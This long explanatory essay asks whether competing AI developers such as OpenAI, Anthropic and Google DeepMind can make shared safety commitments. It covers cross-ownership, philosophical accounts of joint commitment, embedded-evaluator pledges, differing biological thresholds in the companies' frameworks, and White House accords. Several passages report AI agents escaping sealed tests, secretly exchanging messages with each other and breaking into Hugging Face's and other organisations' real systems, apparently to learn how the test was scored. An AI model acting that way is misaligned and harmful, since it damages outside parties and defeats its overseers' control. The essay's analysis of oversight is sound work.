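# Whether Independent AI Developers Can Issue Shared Safety Commitments

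## The developers, their promises and the question

A shared AI safety commitment is a promise that companies building the most advanced AI systems make to one another about how they will limit the dangers of their products. It might cover which tests a new system must pass before release, which outsiders may examine it, what warnings the companies owe each other after an accident, or how fast they all proceed. The leading companies have signed several joint texts on safety since 2023. Seven of them made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and six signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. The signatories compete for the same customers, engineers and chips, and none of them can give orders to another. How much such a promise can achieve is disputed, and the answer depends a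 good deal on what "can" means.

### Who the developers are

A developer is a company that trains its own AI models rather than building products on another company's. At the end of 2026, most leading developers are based in the United States. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both based in San Francisco. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's Californian parent company. Meta, Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, Amazon and Microsoft also train large models, though Amazon and Microsoft matter at least as much for the computing power they rent to others.

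The other large group is in China, with DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou and Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi in Beijing. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral AI, in Paris. Nobody keeps an official list of frontier developers, and people disagree about how highly a developer must rank to count as one.

Many of these companies' safety promises are based on one procedure, in which the developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities and adds protections if it has them. Four terms describe its parts.

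A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. One example is GPT-6.2, which was OpenAI's latest model in December 2026 according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Shares Slide 3%*. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now far behind the frontier, so a promise about "frontier models" covers different systems every year unless it defines the term by a fixed measure.

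A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI abilities call for which protections. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework. Each company writes and can revise its framework on its own.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires the developer to do more. OpenAI set one for biology in the April 2025 version of its framework. If a model could give real help to someone with only basic technical training who wanted to make a known biological or chemical weapon, OpenAI would not release the model without safeguards that the company judged sufficient.

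An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or audits its controls. One example is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which measures, among other things, the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. Some evaluators are based inside the developer instead of visiting. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, Business Today reported.

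### What "independent" means when rivals own shares in each other

Developers own stakes in one another and buy from one another, sometimes on an enormous scale. A developer still counts as independent if it has separate owners and management, even when other companies hold minority stakes in it. The most important factor is who chooses its directors.

Anthropic is the hardest case. When its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as cited in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Converting all of its notes would raise Amazon's share to 23.6%, but a cap limits conversion, and Amazon chose not to waive it for the flotation. Before the flotation, a contract capped Google's holding at 15% (Fortune, 2026).

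None of these shares carries a vote. Anthropic described the arrangement in October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. One special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders run, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the majority of the directors and can remove them. Business partners hold a non-voting class of stock, which generally becomes voting stock only when the partner sells it to an unrelated buyer. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same document that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He may well be right, but either way, neither Amazon nor Google can use its shares to vote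 for Anthropic to adopt or abandon a safety promise.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is similar in size. It was 24% in September 2026, down from 25% in June, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relied on TechCrunch's reporting. Older accounts give a larger number, which was correct when they were written. Microsoft's filing of October 2025, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, put the stake at roughly 27% after a restructuring of OpenAI. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that the restructuring left OpenAI's original non-profit with 26%, and Infobae adds that Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI at that time.

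The developers also share investors. Fortune reports that Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, committed $10 billion, and both bought more shares at the flotation. Amazon holds about 5% of OpenAI after investing $50 billion. That figure is less certain than the others because it comes from *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, an article on the investment site Insider Monkey that relays a Financial Times report. If it is right, Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic while selling models of their own.

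The developers are independent on paper, and the votes support this, but they depend on their suppliers. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic has also signed for chips in the data centres of SpaceX, another company that Musk runs. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, and the cloud companies keep a fee on each sale.

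OpenAI's ties to Microsoft also run in both directions. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Bishop (2026) noted in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than Microsoft earned from Xbox.

These bills affect safety promises because a developer that agrees to hold back a model for three months still owes its suppliers for that time, and some of those suppliers sell competing models. Suppliers can also see commercial information. Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms on their platforms, and that its partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the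 Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, said in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. On the other hand, a company that owns 13% of a rival may have slightly less reason to race against it, but a shareholder without a vote cannot make the rival show the same restraint.

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face is another kind of tie, between a supplier and a distributor. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish models for others to download. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion, and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). The US Department of Justice has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia a basic distribution point for AI, according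 to two people familiar with the matter cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia says that Hugging Face will keep working with a range of chip, cloud and AI companies.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Hugging Face was also the victim of the incident that did most to change the mood. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, and developers test agents' hacking skill in environments meant to be sealed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of such a test and broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. At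 the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Both companies had safety frameworks, but the outside organisations that were harmed had no say in them.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling on the industry to coordinate its pace and restrain work on the most advanced systems, so that researchers could understand the threats better. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed it within days. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that three days after the essay Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working with the other two companies on safety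 for several weeks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites unnamed sources who also placed the discussions before the essay. By these accounts, Amodei's call made public an effort that had already begun. The July break-in may have prompted that effort, since the dates fit, but none of the three companies has said so in these accounts.

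### Four senses of "can"

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised one another to hold back every new frontier model until the same external evaluator had tested it. Could they do that? The question has at least four meanings.

The question may be a legal one. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and product release dates are a sensitive subject even when the motive is safety. Participants in the September talks differed on this. Anthropic had proposed a limited antitrust waiver, an official exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane said the three companies did not need one.

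The question may be about content. The developers would have to agree on which models count as new, which tests the evaluator runs, how long the evaluator may take and what result stops a release. Agreeing in principle that testing is good does little to settle these details. Each company already has thresholds in its own framework, and a common rule would require at least some of them to change theirs.

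Another question is whether the developers can bind themselves, which means giving someone else, such as a court, a regulator, or an industry body that can punish its members, the power to hold them to their word. A company's own charter can help, but it is not enough. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. This lets them make promises that could reduce profits, but it does not by itself give another developer, such as OpenAI, any right to enforce those promises.

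The final question is whether the developers would keep the commitment. Answering it means predicting how they would behave perhaps two years later, with a rival a few weeks from release and suppliers' bills due. Much depends on what each company expects of the others. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will host evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If every developer takes that position on slowing down, none will start, even if they all sincerely favour it.

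The answers can vary independently. For example, three developers might promise to warn each other of dangerous test results. That promise could be legal, fit on one page and be kept for years, even though no court could have enforced it. If they instead signed a detailed contract to delay their releases, with penalties for whoever releases early, a judge might refuse to enforce it because it restrains competition.

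## What makes a safety commitment shared

Suppose three developers each say that outsiders should test every new frontier model for thirty days before its release, and one of them then releases a model on day ten of testing. Who, if anyone, has a complaint depends on what the three were doing when they said it. There are four possibilities, which news reports tend not to distinguish.

Developers that sign a joint statement may only be giving an opinion, by saying what they believe or asking someone else to act. If one of them then releases a model early, it looks insincere, but it hasn't broken a promise because it never made one.

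They may have made parallel pledges, with each developer promising thirty days on its own account. The early release then breaks a promise, and customers, staff and reporters can say so. The other two developers can too, but only as members of the public, since nobody promised them anything in particular. Each developer can also end its pledge alone by publishing a new policy. Parallel pledges can appear in a single document. At Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies signed one text in which each undertook to publish its own safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four companies that joined later and twelve that have published a framework. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published one by then, and the companies that did publish gained no claim against them.

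A conditional pledge takes the form "we will if they do". If two developers each promise to wait thirty days provided the other waits, neither has to wait alone, but both can also keep their promises without waiting at all. The pledge gets weaker as the condition covers more developers. Anthropic once offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is a little harsh, since rivals at least learn from a conditional offer what would change the company's behaviour, but a single holdout does release everyone from the pledge.

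In a shared commitment, the three developers promise one another to wait thirty days before releasing a new model. They count the days from the same event, use the same definition of a new model, and accept that none of them may drop the rule without answering to the other two. If one releases a model on day ten, the other two can complain that it broke its promise to them.

### Gilbert and Bratman on acting together

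Philosophers disagree about whether acting together creates obligations of this kind by itself. In *Walking Together* (1990), Margaret Gilbert observed that if two people are out for a walk together and one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to object. A stranger who merely happened to be keeping pace would have no such right. Gilbert attributes the difference to what she calls a joint commitment. Once both walkers have openly shown that they are ready to be committed together, and both know it, the commitment belongs to the pair, and neither can rescind it alone. Each owes the other their part, and each has the standing to demand it. Gilbert distinguishes this from moral duty, since she thinks partners in a wicked plan also owe each other their parts, even though morality may forbid them to carry it out.

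In another paper, *Is an Agreement an Exchange of Promises?* (1993), Gilbert argued that the parties to an agreement make one joint decision, rather than simply exchanging two promises as many people assume. If two people exchange plain promises, each stays bound even after the other breaks theirs. If they make their promises conditional on each other's performance, neither has to do anything until the other does. An ordinary agreement binds both parties at once, and a breach by one affects what the other still owes. Two developers that publish separate promises, even identically worded ones, have therefore not yet made an agreement.

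Michael Bratman, Margaret Gilbert's main rival on this question, explains acting together in terms of ordinary individual intentions. In *Shared Intention* (1993) and later in *Shared Agency* (2014), he argues that two people share an intention to paint a house when each intends that they paint it together, each intends to do so partly through the other's intention and by plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. These conditions don't include obligation. Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he attributes these to the assurances they gave and the reliance they invited. For example, two singers can perform a duet together without either being obliged to finish it, if each has announced that he may stop at any moment.

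Bratman's view, that parties can share an intention without being obligated to each other, fits companies better than Gilbert's. A duet that either friend could drop at will would be odd, but companies routinely run joint projects under memoranda that their lawyers have marked as non-binding, and either side may leave. Companies can create obligations by signing a contract, so when two of them cooperate for months without one, the likeliest explanation is that they wanted to cooperate without being obligated. A defender of Gilbert could reply that lawyers write "non-binding" precisely because joint work would otherwise look like a commitment. That is a fair point about how outsiders interpret conduct, but the companies keep cooperating after the disclaimer, as Bratman's view predicts.

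Gilbert is still the better guide to what a shared commitment would contain if developers made one. Every developer would have to openly express readiness to commit, none could withdraw alone, and each would owe it to the others to follow through. Bratman warns against inferring any of this merely because developers work together or say similar things.

### The matched evaluator pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems had begun to help build their own successors (recursive self-improvement), and he believed this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face break-in made him worry that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research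 before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By pacing, he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders should confirm it, not that training should halt.

The plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to check whether the developer followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would need government support for legal reasons. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised only the evaluator access, and Amodei described that promise as unilateral.

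According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Altman replied on X that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same". The article also said that Google and Musk's company had accepted the constraint of evaluators with employee-like access. Its quotations do not support that claim, since Musk and Hassabis only expressed agreement with the essay.

Anthropic and OpenAI made parallel pledges to the public at large, not an agreement with each other. Although Altman's reply can look like the acceptance of an offer, Anthropic had not asked for anything in return. It was going to host evaluators whatever OpenAI did, and OpenAI did not make its own promise depend on Anthropic's. If Anthropic had sent its evaluators home in October, OpenAI would have been no more or less bound than before. In his 30 November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still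 called Anthropic's part voluntary and unilateral.

The two companies then used the same phrase for different actions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. So far, these terms apply only to METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

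OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz set out the terms on his blog, thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
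- Transluce has about six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers.

He noted that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. They also lack access to the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with approved employees unless it involves OpenAI first, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

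OpenAI's defence was that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The defence is accurate, and it points to a gap in the September exchange, where nobody had said what "employee-like" meant. A month later, METR provided a candidate definition when it wrote that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes that passage alongside a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's work there will be narrower than METR had proposed.

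Many people complained. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, had been its technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Mikita Balesni, another former OpenAI safety researcher, said he had asked colleagues why the company was negotiating over access that its chief executive had already promised. These critics could accuse Altman of breaking his word to the public. Anthropic could have made the same accusation, but it was not a party to the pledge.

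Under a shared commitment, Anthropic would also have had grounds for complaint against its rivals. It has opened itself to outside scrutiny. METR used its access to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and that finding alarmed people in the field. A company that lets outsiders publish such findings might reasonably want its rivals to owe it the same openness. But in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its programme as support for its undertakings in the White House accord, so it is measuring itself against a different text.

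### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Amodei's plan took its name from a letter that employees of several developers published on 28 July. The letter launched with 1,134 signatories, all from companies that build frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The number passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of oversight that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SmarterX, which reproduces the request, lists Amodei as a signatory, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence.

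The letter was a joint statement of opinion. The signatories asked a government for tools that do not yet exist, and did not say that they or their employers would use them. An engineer who signs such a letter cannot commit her company. A chief executive might be able to, but Amodei did not commit Anthropic to anything by signing a request to Washington.

Anthropic and OpenAI then both backed the letter as companies, which could in principle have turned an opinion into a pledge. OpenAI's endorsement did not, because it contained nothing anyone could enforce. OpenAI said it believed the world would need to pace AI at some point in the future and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to the statement Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* on his blog, thezvi. Altman was equally careful on a podcast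 that month, saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

If OpenAI had doubled its speed in August, the signatories could have accused it of hypocrisy, but not of breaking a promise. The letter may still have mattered a good deal. Staff and management at each company learned from it how many people at rival companies shared their worry, and seven weeks later Amodei could base a plan on a phrase the whole industry already knew.

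### The cross-tests of 2025

On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had run its own safety tests on the other's public models. They had done this without making many public promises. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that both companies relaxed some of their models' usual external safeguards, which would have interfered with the tests, and that each published its results separately.

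Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It saw some worrying behaviour in the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when a user asked for help with something harmful. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models followed instructions in the right order of priority well, but were less good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

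Of the three cases, this one is most like the walk and the duet. The companies had to want the exercise, fit their plans together, and lower their safeguards for each other's benefit. During the tests, each presumably owed the other something. If OpenAI had used its loosened access to Claude to copy training methods, Anthropic would have had a complaint that no member of the public could make. But the undertaking ended with the tests. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out later, neither company could claim a right to examine the other's new model because it had examined the old one. The cross-tests were a shared activity with short-lived duties, which Bratman's account allows, but not a lasting shared commitment.

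The exercise also lacked a common scale. Each company used its own tests, so a reader can learn what Anthropic found about GPT-4.1 and what OpenAI found about Claude 4, but cannot combine the two results in one ranking. That did no harm in a research exchange, but a rule about which models may be released would need a scale that both companies accept.

### Thresholds that do not line up

Developers' safety frameworks are broadly similar. METR's comparison of the twelve published policies finds that developers say how they will test models for severe risks and how they will respond, including through information security to prevent model theft, safeguards on release, and some form of accountability. An earlier edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), notes that testing typically takes place during training and both before and after release. These similarities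 may not be enough for three developers to make a shared commitment just by promising one another to respect the thresholds they already have.

Biology is a good test case because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all had a threshold for it and all worry about roughly the same event, an attacker making a weapon with a model's help. The table paraphrases the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3).

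| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Biological and chemical | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear |
| Who gets the help | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a first degree in science | Actors with low to medium resources |
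| What counts as crossing | Meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale in reference scenarios |
| Next level up | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can carry out the whole production cycle without people | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme | None |

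The definitions in these rows are not equivalent. OpenAI and Anthropic sort attackers by training, while Google DeepMind sorts them by resources. A virologist with no money falls under Google DeepMind's definition but is too expert for the lower thresholds of the other two. A rich sect whose members have biology degrees could fall under OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions but have too much money for Google DeepMind's. The tasks also differ. A model that helped someone grow a pathogen but not spread it might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, because Anthropic's wording includes deployment.

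The upper levels differ even more. OpenAI's depends on how new the weapon is or how little human work it takes, Anthropic's depends on help to a state, and Google DeepMind had no second level for these weapons. Two of the frameworks include radiological and nuclear weapons in their main lists, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts them among its research categories, for which OpenAI is still working out how to measure the danger.

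Some of these differences may be narrowing. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now separates known from novel chemical and biological weapons, which is closer to how OpenAI divides them. But Anthropic made that change on its own and could change the policy again at any time.

If the three companies now signed the sentence "we will not release a model above our biological threshold without adequate safeguards", each would be committing to a different rule, because each has its own threshold. Of two equally capable models, one could be above its maker's threshold and the other below. The company that held its model back would have no way to show that its rival had broken the promise.

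Even a single definition would leave open how sure a developer must be that a model meets it. Transformer's *Going in blind* described how OpenAI and Anthropic handled this uncertainty when they released new models within an hour of each other in February 2026. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High threshold for hacking, but treated the model as if it had because it could not rule it out. Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It surveyed sixteen employees, who thought it probably could not, and recorded that some uncertainty remained. The two cases concern different abilities, so they do not prove that one company is stricter, but they show that a common rule would have to settle who decides uncertain cases and whether to treat the model in those cases as having crossed the threshold.

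### Why developers agree on processes before limits

Developers find it easier to promise a process, such as testing, reporting or auditing, than a limit, such as a ban on releasing any model above a certain level. This is partly because an outsider can fairly easily check whether a test took place or a report came out, while deciding whether a model has crossed a limit requires judging evidence that the developer itself may find unclear.

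Audits and limits also burden developers differently. An audit takes some staff time and requires some loss of secrecy from every developer, whether it is ahead or behind. A limit restricts the leader most, because the leader reaches it first, and has almost no effect on a company a year behind until that company catches up. The leader therefore has reason to want a high limit and the followers have reason to want a low one, and each can give a respectable safety argument for its preference. Competition law also makes limits harder to agree on, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products is much riskier legally than an agreement to test them.

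A process also leaves the final decision with the developer, which can test a model, publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. A promise about process is therefore worth less than a promise about limits, at least at first, though it may be worth more later. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should meanwhile set voluntary standards together, which he expected to go better with evaluators in place. His argument is sound but incomplete. Three developers cannot hold each other to a limit that none of them can check, and evaluators who publish without a veto would let them check. But the dispute over "employee-like access" shows that when nobody has defined the terms, developers can disagree about a process just as they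 disagree about a threshold.

Developers set limits for themselves. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safety work was not ready. The company will also wait fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is ready. The objection is strong, even though the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

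Amodei wants Congress to pass a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, instead of the 14 Anthropic now waits, and blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed that of humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). By then both companies favoured limits in principle, but a developer could wait Amodei's 90 days and still build a model above the limit Altman and Brockman proposed.

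## How governments take part in joint safety statements

Amodei's waiting period would need an act of Congress, so it depends on the government as well as the developers. Governments have been involved in all four of the main safety texts that developers have signed together since 2023, but their roles have differed.

A government is a convener when it invites the companies, picks the subject and hosts the signing. It is a co-signatory when it also signs the text, though its signature adds little unless the text assigns it a task. It is the recipient when the companies make their promise to it, which lets it complain if they break their word. A government can also be an absentee, which matters most when it is the one that could write the promise into law. These roles can overlap. President Trump convened and signed the accord of September 2026, and his officials later behaved as though the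 companies had an obligation to them to carry it out.

### The White House in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

In July 2023, the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI and Apple joined later. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, the companies promised to test their systems' security internally and externally, make progress on sharing information, and develop technology for detecting AI-generated content. FedScoop noted that the commitments had no explicit rules and mostly concerned future work.

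The White House convened the companies and received their promises, but took on no duties itself. A change of president doesn't cancel those promises, but it can remove the party most likely to object if a company breaks them. After Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep the commitments they had made to the Biden administration, and only some said they would. Inflection AI said its commitments stood, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected less federal pressure on the companies to act in the public interest.

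The British and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each company promised to produce a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to state in it the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

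Developers usually avoid promising limits in joint texts. The two host governments got the companies to do so by letting each company choose its own limits. Companies have kept these promises unevenly.

### Separate promises to one government

The US government also receives safety commitments from individual developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models before their public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and Musk's company, then called xAI, had agreed to these tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, which the department had since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI policy.

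Five competing developers let the same outside body, CAISI, test their models early. This is close to a shared promise to wait for a common evaluator, except that each developer made its promise to the department. If Google released a model without letting CAISI see it first, it would break its promise to CAISI, not to OpenAI. The department can also change the terms for one company without consulting the other four.

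With this approach, rivals that distrust each other don't have to negotiate or show each other their unreleased models. A tester that sees everyone's models could also score them on one scale, which the cross-tests of 2025 lacked.

Trump extended the request to the industry by executive order on 2 June 2026. The order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Anthropic had helped to bring this about in April, when it limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This alarmed officials who had favoured a hands-off policy. Even so, a clause in the order provides that nothing in its testing scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,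 or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy focused on cybersecurity and national security, with broader AI safety a lesser concern.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term the President now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

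The text opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. It then sets out what it calls four layers of controls and audits, for every company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack into or access systems in unintended ways.
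2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected the words about hacking to recent incidents at three of the signatories. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

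The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. Another clause says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. It does not require anyone to propose such a law, and the companies said they were committed to the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them.

The Accord's four layers are parallel pledges in a single document, even though its subtitle, which Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* gives in full, calls it "A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". If the other five companies had walked out before the signing and left Anthropic alone with the President, Anthropic could still have monitored its models, set up an internal team, hired an auditor and given a board committee the job of oversight. The auditor has to come from outside the company, but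 not from a rival. If all six signed and Meta later disbanded its internal team, the other five could carry on as before.

The promise to meet and set standards is the only part of the Accord that resembles a shared commitment, because no company can keep it alone. If Google stopped attending, the other five companies would lose something Google had promised them, and they could say so. But the promise is weak, since a company could attend every meeting, help write a standard, and then not adopt it.

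Trump's signature is harder to classify. He is formally a co-signatory, but the companies do all the work on the layers and the meetings, so he resembles a witness more than a party. Mascellino reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation as a result. The President's presence may still have helped, because Zuckerberg, Musk and Amodei rarely sign anything together and a White House invitation is difficult to refuse.

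### The deadlines of 3 December

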